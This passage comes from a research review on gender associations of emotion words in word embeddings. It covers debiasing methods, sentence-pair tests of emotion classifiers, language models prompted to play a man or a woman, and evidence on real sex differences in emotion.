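| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

They also found that a word's original gender score still predicted how many of its 100 or so nearest neighbours had leaned masculine.

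 The correlation was 0.686 after debiasing, compared with 0.741 before.

*A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a similar result with a simpler classifier. The classifier identified the original gender lean of strongly gendered words from their debiased GloVe vectors with 92% accuracy.

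These accuracies would not carry over to emotion words. Gonen and Goldberg tested words such as "petite", "sassy" and "burly", which lie far out along the gender direction, while most emotion words lie near the middle. The original gender lean of emotion words can change sign with the choice of seed pair, so a classifier would have much less to recover. The mechanism should still carry over. Projection moves a slightly gendered word so little that it keeps nearly all its old neighbours. If "depressed" lay near "therapist" and "pregnancy" before debiasing, it will lie near them afterwards.

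In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) ran the closest test to one on emotion words. They took eight adjectives that people associate with women, including "emotional", "sentimental", "affectionate" and "sympathetic", and ten that people associate with men, including "aggressive", "forceful" and "dominant". They then used WEAT to measure whether the feminine adjectives were closer to words for jobs held mostly by women, such as nurse and receptionist, and the masculine ones to words for jobs held mostly by men. The comparison used no pronouns or other gender words.

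In ordinary GloVe embeddings, the median effect size over ten training runs was 1.14. George and colleagues then tried two methods that act before training, so they did not test projection. The first swaps gendered words in the text, turning some sentences about men into sentences about women. It lowered the effect size only to 1.03. The second, which they designed, adjusts the counts of how often two words occur together. Suppose writers mention male engineers twice as often as female ones, and each mention of a man is three times as likely to include "handsome". If writers mentioned men and women equally often, "handsome" would occur with "engineer" 6/7 as often, so the method reduces the count to that level. This lowered the effect size to 0.81, which is still large.

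The right effect size is hard to determine. George and colleagues point out that "carpenter" may be closer to "strong" than to "emotional" because carpentry takes strength, which has nothing to do with gender. Similarly, "angry" may lie near "soldier" because wars make people angry, and a method that separated the two words would remove information about war along with any stereotype about men.

Removing more directions can distort the embeddings further without lowering measured bias. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove*, removed from one to several principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation in these differences, and the first ten for more than 93%. Removing the first one brought the average projection onto the gender direction almost to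 zero in all three embeddings. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Removing more components also moved the vectors further from their original positions and left words with fewer of their original neighbours.

Removing one direction moves each vector by the length of its projection onto that direction. An emotion word of length 1 with a projection of 0.05 moves by 0.05 and turns by about 3 degrees. Removing more directions can only increase the distance moved. Kresin and colleagues didn't test emotion words, but by the same arithmetic, removing the first component would change these words very little, while removing ten could change them considerably, in directions that have less and less to do with gender.

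### What emotional meaning could be lost

Word vectors hold much information about emotion. Raji and de Melo (2021), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether the vectors could predict people's ratings of how strongly a word conveys an emotion. "Party", for example, conveys more joy than "sea". Their simplest method used the cosine between the vectors for the word and the emotion's name. They also trained a small neural network on some of the ratings and tested it on the rest. The table shows how closely the predictions from GloVe vectors correlated with people's ratings.

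| Emotion | Cosine with the emotion's name | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.360 | 0.704 |
| Fear | 0.137 | 0.723 |
| Joy | 0.352 | 0.678 |
| Sadness | 0.281 | 0.731 |

The gap between the two columns is largest for fear. A word's closeness to "fear" poorly predicts how frightening the word is, but its whole vector predicts this well. The information about fear seems to be spread over many dimensions, which should help it survive the removal of one.

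The damage depends on how much the gender direction overlaps with the directions that encode emotional meaning. Projecting out the gender direction leaves 98% of an emotional direction's length if the cosine between the two is 0.2, and 87% if it is 0.5.

Debiasing is most likely to remove information about dominance, or how much in control a word sounds. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) found directions in GloVe that predict people's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, with correlations of 0.73, 0.58 and 0.67. Plisiecki then found a direction for each of 27 emotions, using 58,009 Reddit comments that readers had labelled with those emotions. Dominance mostly tracked valence, since pleasant emotions also sound more in control. But anger, annoyance and disgust had more dominance than fear and nervousness once Plisiecki removed the effect of valence.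 Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so dominance is an important part of what distinguishes them.

Dominant words also lean masculine in GloVe, as Caliskan and colleagues found. Removing the gender direction could therefore remove some information about dominance and make anger look more like fear. The loss is probably small, because gender accounts for only about 4% of the variation in dominance, while Plisiecki's dominance direction accounts for about 45%. Even if the other dimensions made up for none of the loss, the dominance direction would still account for roughly 41%, and its correlation with people's ratings would fall from 0.67 to 0.64.

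Debiasing would change the similarity between the two emotion words even less. If "anger" has a projection of 0.05 on the gender direction, "fear" has one of −0.05 and their cosine is 0.600, removing the gender component raises the cosine to 0.604. Debiasing would remove more from an embedding in which "anger" leaned as strongly toward one gender as "nurse" does.

Results from a practical task also suggest that removing one direction does little harm. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* describes

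 an experiment in which researchers removed the he–she direction from GloVe and tested a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. According to the 2019 paper, the program's accuracy on a standard test went from 86.98% to 87.20%, while its scores for avoiding biased conclusions about gender rose by between 25% and 160%. Removing a random direction changed those scores by 6% at most. The test measured general understanding, so a small loss in the ability to tell anger from fear could have gone unnoticed.

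Heavier debiasing is more likely to damage embeddings. Dwyer and colleagues debiased each of six embeddings successively for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and social class. The embeddings then solved fewer analogies, and the embedding from the language model GPT-2 returned "uncle" for every analogy that involved "man" and "woman".

A method that targets stereotypes in general could damage emotion words even more directly. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026, *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*) removed directions for warmth and competence, the two qualities by which people tend to judge social groups. They found that this largely preserved the structure of the embeddings, but they did not examine emotion words. Warmth is part of the meaning of "affectionate" and "tender", so removing it takes away some of what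 makes them emotion words.

Researchers could measure the loss with existing data. They would train Raji and de Melo's network once on the original vectors and once on the debiased ones, then compare how well each version predicts the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness. Repeating the test after removing the same number of random directions from the original vectors would show how much of any loss is specific to gender.

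## Do gendered emotion words affect systems that read or attribute emotion?

Most emotion classifiers give slightly different scores to sentences that differ only in whether they use "he" or "she", and the difference often contradicts the stereotype. Large language models follow the stereotype closely when researchers tell them to play a man or a woman, but a newer test that used described scenes found almost no effect. Only one experiment, on depression in medical notes, comes close to tracing such a difference to the word vectors.

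### Changing one word in a sentence

The largest test dates from 2018, when static embeddings were still common in emotion classifiers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad filled templates such as "___ feels ___" and "The conversation with ___ was ___" with a person and a word from their lists of emotion words. The person was either a first name or a phrase such as "my daughter" or "my son". They added four templates without emotion words, for a total of 8,640 sentences. In a competition, 50 teams built programs to rate the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The teams also had to run their programs on these sentences, and learned only afterwards what they were for.

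The teams submitted 219 systems, each rating either one emotion or valence (how positive the tweet is). For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for sentences that differed only in the gender of the person. Because they were running 438 tests, they used a significance threshold about 400 times stricter than usual.

| What the systems rated | No significant difference | Higher scores for women | Higher scores for men |
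|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 |

About three quarters of the systems consistently scored one gender higher, but each by less than 0.03 on average, or 3% of the scale. The largest gap for any single pair of sentences was 0.34. In the systems with no significant difference, scores still typically differed by about 0.04 within a pair, but the differences cancelled out because some favoured women and others favoured men. Most of these systems also did poorly at rating ordinary tweets.

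Only the result for joy clearly fits the stereotype. More systems gave higher anger scores to sentences about women than to those about men, and nearly twice as many gave higher fear scores to sentences about men as to those about women. One reason may be that the man or woman mentioned is often not the one who feels the emotion. In "This man made me feel scared", the man causes the fear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention the stereotype that situations involving men are more frightening, which would fit the fear results. The competition also asked for the emotion of the person who wrote the tweet, so a high anger score for "My sister feels furious" is, strictly speaking, an estimate of the writer's anger.

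The word vectors may not be responsible for these differences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple system of their own that used no embeddings and learned only from which words occurred in the training tweets. It still gave men slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores, so the tweets alone were enough to produce a gender difference. But 21 of the 46 competing anger systems consistently gave women higher scores, so something else in their design must have outweighed the effect of the tweets. It could have been the embeddings, emotion dictionaries or learning method, but the teams combined these in too many ways to tell which.

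Classifiers built on Transformers give similar results. Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, trained BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 to label tweets as anger, fear, joy or sadness, and tested them on 1,400 of the same sentence pairs. Changing the gender rarely changed the label. For BERT and GPT-2, the probability of the predicted label changed by 0.002 to 0.027 on average. Both models gave slightly higher probabilities to anger in sentences about women and to sadness in sentences about men, the reverse of the stereotype.

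The same models did worse on sentences adapted from a collection of stereotypes that people had written. For example, one classifier labelled "Men know how to drive" as joy and "Women know how to drive" as fear. T5's anger and fear labels differed enough between the genders to fail a common fairness test, which requires the less favoured group to receive a label at least 80% as often as the other. Gender can influence the label more when a sentence has no emotion word, because an emotion word largely determines the label.

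Kadan and colleagues also looked for the stereotype in the text such models learn from. They collected sentences containing both an emotion word and a word for a man or a woman, and counted how often each emotion occurred.

| Emotion | Wikipedia, men | Wikipedia, women | Books, men | Books, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12.1% | 13.4% | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Fear | 12.6% | 15.1% | 22.0% | 24.0% |
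| Joy | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Sadness | 34.5% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

Fear is the only emotion that leans toward the same gender in both Wikipedia and books. It leans toward women, as people expect. Anger leans toward women in Wikipedia and toward men in books. BERT was trained on both, so its training text did not consistently link anger with men, at least among words in the same sentence.

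### From word vectors to a depression label

Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, traced a gender association from word vectors to a classifier's decisions. They first measured how far words connected with depression, such as "depressed", "anxiety" and "falling asleep", lay from zero along the gender direction in four embeddings. The two static embeddings were word2vec, trained on Google News, and BioWordVec, a fastText embedding trained on medical papers. The other two came from BERT and Clinical-BERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes.

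The depression words leaned feminine in the two general embeddings and masculine in the two medical ones. The masculine lean is surprising because doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so medical text evidently doesn't always reproduce the pattern in medical statistics.

Next, they trained classifiers to recognise depression in intensive-care notes, using 90 notes with depression and 90 without for each gender. They tested the classifiers on 312 other notes, each in two versions, one with "he" and one with "she". Since the two versions describe the same patient, real differences between men's and women's symptoms can't affect the comparison. Changing the pronouns changed a classifier's answer for 10 to 30 of the notes, or roughly 3% to 10%.

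Sogancioglu and Kaya measured unfairness by comparing how often a classifier missed depression in the two versions. They divided the lower rate by the higher one, so 1 means equal treatment. The table gives the results for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. The gender in brackets is the one whose depression the classifier missed less often.

| Embedding | Lean of the depression words | Trained on original notes | Trained on notes without gendered pronouns | Trained on original and gender-swapped notes |
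|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.04, feminine | 0.90 (women) | 0.36 (women) | 0.97 (men) |
| BioWordVec | 0.09, masculine | 0.90 (men) | 0.72 (men) | 0.97 (men) |
| BERT | 0.02, feminine | 0.95 (women) | 0.76 (women) | 0.97 (women) |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04, masculine | 0.81 (women) | 0.62 (men) | 0.97 (women) |

The best available evidence that a lean in the vectors can affect a decision about a person comes from the classifiers trained on notes without gendered pronouns. These classifiers couldn't learn from the notes that "he" or "she" goes with depression. When "she" appeared in a test note, they could respond only to where its vector lay relative to those of words they had learned about. In all four cases, they missed depression less often in the gender that the depression words leaned toward. The evidence isn't perfect, because the training notes may have contained other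 gendered words, such as "wife".

The strength of the words' gender association poorly predicted the size of its effect on the classifier. The depression words had a gender association more than twice as strong in BioWordVec as in the Google News embedding, but the classifier using Google News was much less fair. It missed depression only about a third as often in the "she" versions of the notes as in the "he" versions. These ratios depend on a small number of missed notes, so they could change considerably with another sample.

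Removing the pronouns from the training notes made all four of these classifiers less fair. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each training note instead raised the ratio to 0.97 for every embedding, with almost no loss of accuracy, because each set of symptoms now appeared with both pronouns and the same label. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, improved little, with ratios of 0.88 to 0.97 before the change and 0.90 to 0.97 after it. The method suits notes in which someone else refers to the patient as "he" or "she". Sogancioglu and Kaya point out that it would be harder to apply to people's own writing, where gender may show in the whole text.

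### Emotions that classifiers miss in men's writing

A classifier can also treat women's and men's writing differently without being given the writer's gender. *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task* (Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou, 2022) compared emotion classifiers trained on women's writing with classifiers trained on men's. Those trained on women's writing often performed better, although the pattern reversed for some emotions.

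Odbal and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the bias. The most successful was adversarial training, in which a second program is trained to predict the writer's gender from the classifier's internal numbers, and the classifier is trained to make those predictions fail. This lowered their measure of bias, which uses the share of each emotion that a classifier correctly detects, by 0.02 to 0.03, and reduced performance by less than one point. Unlike projection, adversarial training changes the classifier during training and leaves the original word vectors unchanged.

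In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger sample of 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and choose a mood tag for each post. The posts came from almost 147,000 people who gave their gender as male or female. The researchers chose 16 mood tags, from "lonely" to "furious", and tested whether a classifier correctly labelled each post as positive or negative.

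The mood tags matter because most emotion datasets use labels from readers rather than writers. If readers misjudge men's feelings, a classifier that copies their mistakes will look accurate. Smirnov et al. found signs of this problem in a smaller dataset of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events. The writers had named the emotion they felt, and readers tried to guess it after the researchers removed the word. The readers were wrong for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's.

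On TalkLife, the researchers tested five Transformer classifiers, three emotion dictionaries and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They preregistered the analysis of the classifiers and dictionaries, but not of the language models.

The classifiers and dictionaries misclassified positive posts as negative, or the reverse, more often when the writer was a man. This difference was significant in 43 of 45 combinations of model and emotion, and in 115 of 144 combinations of model and mood tag. No combination had significantly more errors on women's posts. All nine language models also made more errors on men's posts.

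To show the practical effect, Smirnov and colleagues imagined a group of women and a group of men who express an emotion equally often. They calculated how much more of it a classifier would find among the women:

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1,

where e is the error rate for women and Δ is the extra error for men. If a classifier detects 60% of women's sad posts and 50% of men's, k is 0.6/0.5 − 1, or 20%. Across all combinations of model and mood tag, k went as high as 50%, and it exceeded 10% in 48% of them.

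| Mood tag | Average k |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Happy | 9.7% |
| Afraid | 9.1% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

For comparison, the paper cites earlier work that found a 40% rise in sadness on social media in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. But the paper's calculation compares an all-female group with an all-male one, the most extreme case. In the example above, if the share of men on a forum fell from 60% to 40%, the classifier would detect only about 4% more sadness. The effect therefore matters much more when comparing a mostly female forum with a mostly male one than when tracking a single forum from week to week.

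The low figures for "angry" and "annoyed" seem to reflect the stereotype, as if classifiers handled men's anger better than men's loneliness. The high figure for "furious" doesn't fit that explanation. The test also ignored confusion between negative emotions, so labeling a man's sadness as anger would have counted as correct.

Gendered emotion words in an embedding can't explain all of these errors. The dictionaries also did worse on men's posts, and they contain no word vectors, only lists of rated words and some rules. Men may put less of what they feel into words, which would leave any program with less to detect.

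### Language models in the role of a man or a woman

Chatbots can also be asked what emotion a person would feel in a situation. *Angry Men, Sad Women* tested five language models (GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2) on 7,586 descriptions of emotional events from an international survey. The researchers told each model to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. They had almost 213,000 answers after removing those longer than one word.

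| Emotion | Answers in the role of a man | Answers in the role of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

These differences are far larger than those in the sentence-pair tests, and they match people's beliefs almost perfectly. The largest Llama model answered "anger" 3,270 times when responding as a man and 645 times when responding as a woman. Mistral-7b had the smallest differences, followed by GPT-4.

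In a survey, a woman reported feeling anger during a serious argument with someone dear to her. Given her description, the smallest Llama model answered "anger" when responding as a man and "sadness" when responding as a woman.

The researchers checked the middle-sized Llama model against the survey more systematically, this time making it choose from the survey's seven emotions. In the table, precision for anger, for example, is the share of the model's "anger" answers that matched the respondent's report. Recall for anger is the share of events reported as anger that the model also labeled "anger".

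| Emotion and role | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Anger, woman | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Sadness, man | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Sadness, woman | 0.46 | 0.98 |

When answering as a man, the model recognised nearly all the angry events, but about half of its "anger" answers were wrong. When answering as a woman, it missed half the angry events and answered "sadness" more than twice as often as it should have. Survey respondents were asked for examples of each emotion, so the data contain about as many sad events as angry ones. They are evidence that the model misjudged these events, but they don't measure how often women and men feel anger in daily life.

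The instructions probably made the differences larger. One told the model that "staying true to the characteristics and attributes of this role" was critical, which comes close to asking for a stereotype. The models also had to name a single emotion, and the researchers set them to always give their most likely answer. If a model gives anger a probability of 51% and sadness 49% for a man, and the reverse for a woman, it will answer "anger" every time for the man and "sadness" every time for the woman, although each probability differs by only two percentage points between them.

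Later models behave similarly under similar instructions. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) used events from the same survey with GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and another Mistral model, and gave each role a nationality as well as a gender. The models attributed anger and shame more often to men, and sadness and fear more often to women. Joy was about equal, unlike in the earlier study. Only the direction of these results deserves much weight, because in the table of accuracy scores, adding "male" to the role raises accuracy for anger by exactly 0.05 in 15 of 16 countries, which is implausibly regular for real data.

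Herbert and colleagues got a different result when they asked six models to choose a person's likely emotions from a list of 26. They used 1,000 captions that describe people in photographs, with a male and a female version of each. Only 4 of their 155 statistical tests had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about eight, so the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that most of the models are biased for at least one emotion. None of those four tests concerned anger, fear, sadness or happiness. For GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025 and the newest of the six, the p-values for anger, fear and sadness were all 0.95 or higher.

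These tests could have missed a small effect. They compare how often a model chose each emotion for men and for women, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Counting the captions for which the answer changed would be more sensitive. Still, a difference as large as the one in *Angry Men, Sad Women* would have been hard to miss. The models were given captions describing a scene and asked about someone else's emotions, and they could choose several, so a slight preference for one emotion was less likely to decide the answer.

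Herbert and her co-authors also tried to remove gender bias from a Mistral model. Telling it to disregard gender bias made little difference, and showing it a matched pair of examples raised the number of emotions with a significant gender difference from one to five. Further training on captions with swapped genders removed every significant difference, but it did so by making the model choose about 21 of the 26 emotions for every caption, up from about 3, which left little room for differences between genders. The retrained model also never chose anger.

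None of this work on language models shows that static embeddings caused the behaviour. A language model learns its own vectors during training instead of using word2vec or GloVe vectors, so debiasing a static embedding would leave a chatbot's answers unchanged. The stereotype may appear in both language models and static embeddings because both learn from human writing.

### Do scores inside an embedding predict bias in an application?

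Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that an embedding's WEAT score usually had no relation to the bias of programs trained on it. They were testing an assumption often made in debiasing research, that a lower bias score in an embedding means fairer behaviour in the programs that use it. They trained programs to work out to whom a pronoun refers or to detect hate speech, using English and Spanish embeddings with different amounts of bias, including some more biased than the originals. They advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

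Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the 2021 study had compared two different biases. One of the study's WEAT tests measured whether words for mathematics are closer to male words and words for the arts are closer to female words. The pronoun task used sentences about occupations, such as one in which a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients". An embedding could be biased about school subjects but not about occupations.

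They therefore repeated the experiment in English with WEAT word lists taken from the data for each task. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias, partly by deleting stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text and by moving chosen word vectors closer together or further apart. The table shows how closely WEAT scores correlated with gender bias in the application, across several measures of performance and two types of embedding.

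| Application | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with the standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Working out to whom a pronoun refers | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Detecting hate speech against men or women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias in the pronoun task very well but still failed for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task resembles WEAT because the program has to connect "he" or "she" with an occupation. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, and a hateful word doesn't always make it hate speech.

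The strong correlation comes partly from the study's design. The researchers altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the word lists they then used to measure bias, and some of the alterations were extreme. The correlation would probably be weaker among ordinary embeddings, which differ much less from one another. Even with a WEAT score of 0, the pronoun program did better on stereotypical sentences than on counter-stereotypical ones, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

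Neither study tested an emotion task. Rating the anger in a tweet is more like detecting hate speech, because the program judges a whole message, so the gender association of "angry" may be a poor predictor of how such a program treats women and men. Deciding who is angry in "The woman argued with the man because he was angry" is more like the pronoun task, and a masculine association for "angry" could well affect the answer. Researchers could test both predictions by training the same programs on original and debiased vectors and running them on sentence pairs like those from 2018.

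## Do the associations record real differences between women and men?

One argument for keeping the gender associations of emotion words is that they are accurate. They could be accurate about what women and men feel, about what they show and write, or about how texts describe them. Researchers find little or no difference between the sexes when people report their feelings as they occur. Differences in expression and writing exist but are small, and several are the opposite of what the stereotype predicts. The case for accuracy is strongest for how the training text describes women and men, but that text is a poor sample of them.

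### What people feel

In *Are Women the More Emotional Sex?* (Barrett, Robin and colleagues, 1998), participants first described their emotional lives in general, and the women reported being more anxious, sadder and happier than the men did. The same participants then rated their emotions at particular moments for a week, and the averages of these ratings showed no sex difference. An earlier study that followed people for two to three months had the same result.

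Nobody can count every sad moment of their life, so people answer general questions about their emotions by estimating. Their beliefs about their own sex may influence the estimate. Alternatively, women may remember emotional episodes better than men do, in which case their general answers would reflect memory more than belief. Under either explanation, general answers are not a good count of feelings. Momentary ratings could miss a sex difference confined to rare, intense emotions, because an ordinary week may contain no real fury or grief.

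In *Little evidence for sex or ovarian hormone influences on affective variability*, Weigard, Loviska and Beltz (2021) followed people for much longer and examined how much their moods changed. Every night for 75 days, 142 participants rated ten positive and ten negative feelings, including "happy", "proud", "irritable" and "afraid". The researchers calculated how widely each person's mood swung, how much one day's mood carried over to the next, and whether mood followed a cycle of up to a week. In the comparisons of men with women, the data were 2.1 to 3.7 times more likely if the sexes did not differ than if they did. Starting from even odds, that makes the probability of no difference 68% to 79%. If there is a difference, it is probably very small, and men's positive moods may vary more than women's.

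This evidence is modest and only indirectly relevant to emotion words. Two people's moods can swing equally widely around different averages. The study included only 30 men, too few to detect a small difference reliably. Weigard and colleagues also averaged all ten negative feelings into one score. If men were more often irritable and women more often afraid, as the stereotype predicts, the two differences could cancel out.

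Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a feminine association for "depressed" could be accurate about diagnoses, even if the association for "sad" is no evidence about everyday sadness.

The most recent evidence comes from *Men and women are from the same planet* (Imbault, Slioussar and colleagues, 2026), in which English and Russian speakers saw a word and a small human figure. They moved the figure as close to the word, or as far from it, as they thought the person it represented would like to be. Women used a wider range of distances than men. When the figure's sex changed, participants adjusted their answers in the right direction, so they had some accurate knowledge of how the other sex responds.

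A wider range fits the belief that women are more emotional, but it doesn't explain why anger in particular leans masculine. The task is also more like a general question than a momentary report, since participants had time to consider what a man or a woman would prefer. And men's and women's word ratings usually differ only slightly. In one large set of English ratings, men and women differed on the pleasantness of fewer than 100 words (0.8%), by a conservative estimate.

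People may also misjudge their own sex. In a study reported in *The good, the bad, and the male*, participants rated words with apparent gender differences in pleasantness, then estimated how most women and most men would rate them. Women's own ratings matched their estimates for women, but men's own ratings differed notably from their estimates for men. The paper attributes this to declining esteem for stereotypically male attributes.

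Together, these studies provide little evidence that "sad" leans feminine and "angry" leans masculine because women feel sad more often and men feel angry more often.

### What people show and write

People can feel the same emotion and show it differently. In two experiments published in 1998, undergraduates watched emotional films. The women were more expressive than the men but did not report feeling more emotion.

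Most of the evidence on expression comes from children. Chaplin and Aldao's 2013 meta-analysis combined 166 studies with 21,709 participants, from infants to adolescents. Girls showed more positive emotion than boys (by 0.08 standard deviations) and more sadness, anxiety and sympathy (by 0.10), while boys showed more anger and similar outward-directed emotions (by 0.09). These directions match the stereotype and the order of happiness, sadness and anger that Li and colleagues found in Chinese word vectors. But the differences are tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen girl would show more sadness than a randomly chosen boy about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

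The differences varied with age and with who the children were with. Boys showed more outward-directed emotion, such as anger, than girls before school age (0.17) and in middle childhood (0.13), but adolescent girls showed more of it than adolescent boys (0.27). A masculine association for "anger" would therefore fit children better than adolescents. Girls' lead in positive emotion grew to 0.20 in middle childhood and 0.28 in adolescence. The sexes differed less when children were with their parents, and boys' lead in outward-directed emotion was larger when they were with other children or alone.

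*From Developmental Timing to Clinical Visibility*, a narrative review, interprets such findings as differences in style of expression, not in emotional capacity. Some of the difference may also come from the observers. Plant and her co-authors found that viewers who expect sadness in women tend to see it in women's faces, and Barrett notes that sex differences rarely appear when researchers measure expressions with electrodes on the facial muscles instead of relying on human judges.

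Writing is closer to the text embeddings are trained on. Hipson and Mohammad (*PoKi*, 2020) analysed about 61,000 poems that schoolchildren had submitted to a website run by the publisher Scholastic. They inferred each child's gender from the first name, using only names that belong to one sex at least 95% of the time in US records. They averaged the ratings of the words in each poem for valence, arousal and dominance.

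*Exploration of Gender Differences in COVID-19 Discourse on Reddit* (Aggarwal, Rabinovich and Stevenson, 2020) made a similar comparison for adults, using posts by 10,421 men and 5,630 women who had stated their gender on the site. A program trained on ratings of 20,000 words scored each post on the same three dimensions.

The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations. For the poems, this is the gap between the published averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

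| Dimension | Children's poems | Reddit, general posts | Reddit, posts about COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.21, higher for girls | 0.04, higher for women | 0.12, higher for women |
| Arousal | 0.15, higher for boys | 0.11, higher for men | 0.14, higher for men |
| Dominance | no significant difference | 0.19, higher for men | 0.18, higher for men |

Whether boys' or girls' poems scored higher on arousal is slightly uncertain. Hipson and Mohammad write that boys' poems did, and give the word "fun" as an example, but in their table of averages, girls' poems scored higher.

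For adults, all three directions match those that Caliskan and colleagues found in English embeddings. The match is weaker for particular emotions. Girls used more intense words for joy in their poems, by 0.16 standard deviations, but boys used more intense words for all three negative emotions: anger (0.13), fear (0.10) and sadness (0.09). An embedding that associates "fear" and "sadness" with women would show the opposite of the pattern in these children's poems.

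These scores measure vocabulary, so they can misrepresent the feeling in a poem. One cheerful poem about Halloween scored high in fear because it contained "monster", "ghost", "witch" and "scary". The emotion scores also seem to average only the words on each emotion's list, so the anger score would measure the strength of a child's anger words but not their number. A single favourite word can also affect the results. "Love" made up 1.94% of the words in girls' poems and 1.19% in boys', which accounts for a notable part of the difference in valence.

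On Reddit, subject matter may explain some of the differences. Friends, family and feelings were the main topic of 26% of women's posts about COVID and 7% of men's, while politics was the main topic of 17% of men's and 7% of women's. The scoring program, which relied on vectors from a version of BERT, could also have contributed. If those vectors link words for women with low dominance, a post that mentions women would score lower on dominance whatever its tone.

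Gender differences in the emotion people express in writing can even be the reverse of those in the emotion they report feeling. Aggarwal and colleagues found that men wrote more negatively about COVID on Reddit than women did, although women had reported more negative emotion about the pandemic in an earlier survey. A researcher who inferred distress from the Reddit posts would therefore have concluded that men were more distressed, contrary to the survey.

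### What texts say about women and men

Differences in how women and men write can only weakly affect an embedding's gender associations. Training doesn't use information about who wrote a sentence, and gender seed words such as "he" and "woman" mostly refer to the people a text is about. Somebody who writes "I was furious" places "furious" near "I", whatever their sex. Of 120 poems that Hipson and Mohammad checked by hand, 85 were in the first person. An embedding trained on such poems might barely reflect the fact that boys use stronger anger words than girls do.

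Texts do not describe a representative sample of women and men. Novelists give characters the emotions the plot requires, and a heroine invented by a male novelist is evidence of his ideas about women. Newspapers write about ministers, athletes, defendants and victims, usually when something has gone wrong or somebody has won.

This selection can create a gender association even if writers describe both sexes in the same way. Suppose half of a newspaper's references to men, but only a quarter of its references to women, are in stories about conflict. Suppose also that "angry" appears near 4% of references to people in those stories and near 1% in all others, regardless of sex. "Angry" then appears near 2.5% of all references to men and 1.75% of all references to women. The word leans masculine because a larger share of the paper's references to men are in conflict stories, even though within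 each kind of story it appears at the same rate near women and men.

Gender associations in an embedding have the best claim to accuracy as descriptions of the text it was trained on, such as a newspaper. Researchers can check them by counting words in that text. Word frequency and ambiguous words can still distort the vectors, and the associations may not hold in other texts. In the sentences that Kadan and colleagues counted, for example, anger was slightly more common with women in Wikipedia and with men in books.

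### What researchers can check against statistics

Researchers can also check the gender associations of occupation words against census data. They can test whether "nurse" lies closer to feminine words than "carpenter" does, and whether ranking many occupations by this closeness matches ranking them by the share of workers who are women. Garg and colleagues compared embeddings with employment statistics in this way, decade by decade.

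No similar count exists for anger or fear. Emotions are harder to count than jobs because they have no clear beginning or end and vary in strength. Surveys can ask how often people feel angry, but Barrett and colleagues showed that the difference between women and men depends on whether the question is about life in general or the present moment. The same embedding could therefore look accurate or inaccurate depending on which survey a researcher compares it with.

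Other social statistics can still show whether gender associations are related to life outside the text. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* trained a separate word2vec embedding for each of 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.), using English-language tweets from 2018. It projected themed lists of words onto a gender direction in each embedding, then tested whether the average scores correlated with official measures of inequality.

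| Word list | Social statistic | Places compared | Share of variation explained | When the words lean more feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Women's political empowerment | Countries | 28% | empowerment is higher |
| Government | Women in ministerial positions | Countries | 25% | there are more women ministers |
| Science and technology | Women's share of mathematics and computing degrees | US regions | 28% | women's share is higher |
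| Crime | Women's share of state legislators | US regions | 42% | women's share is lower |
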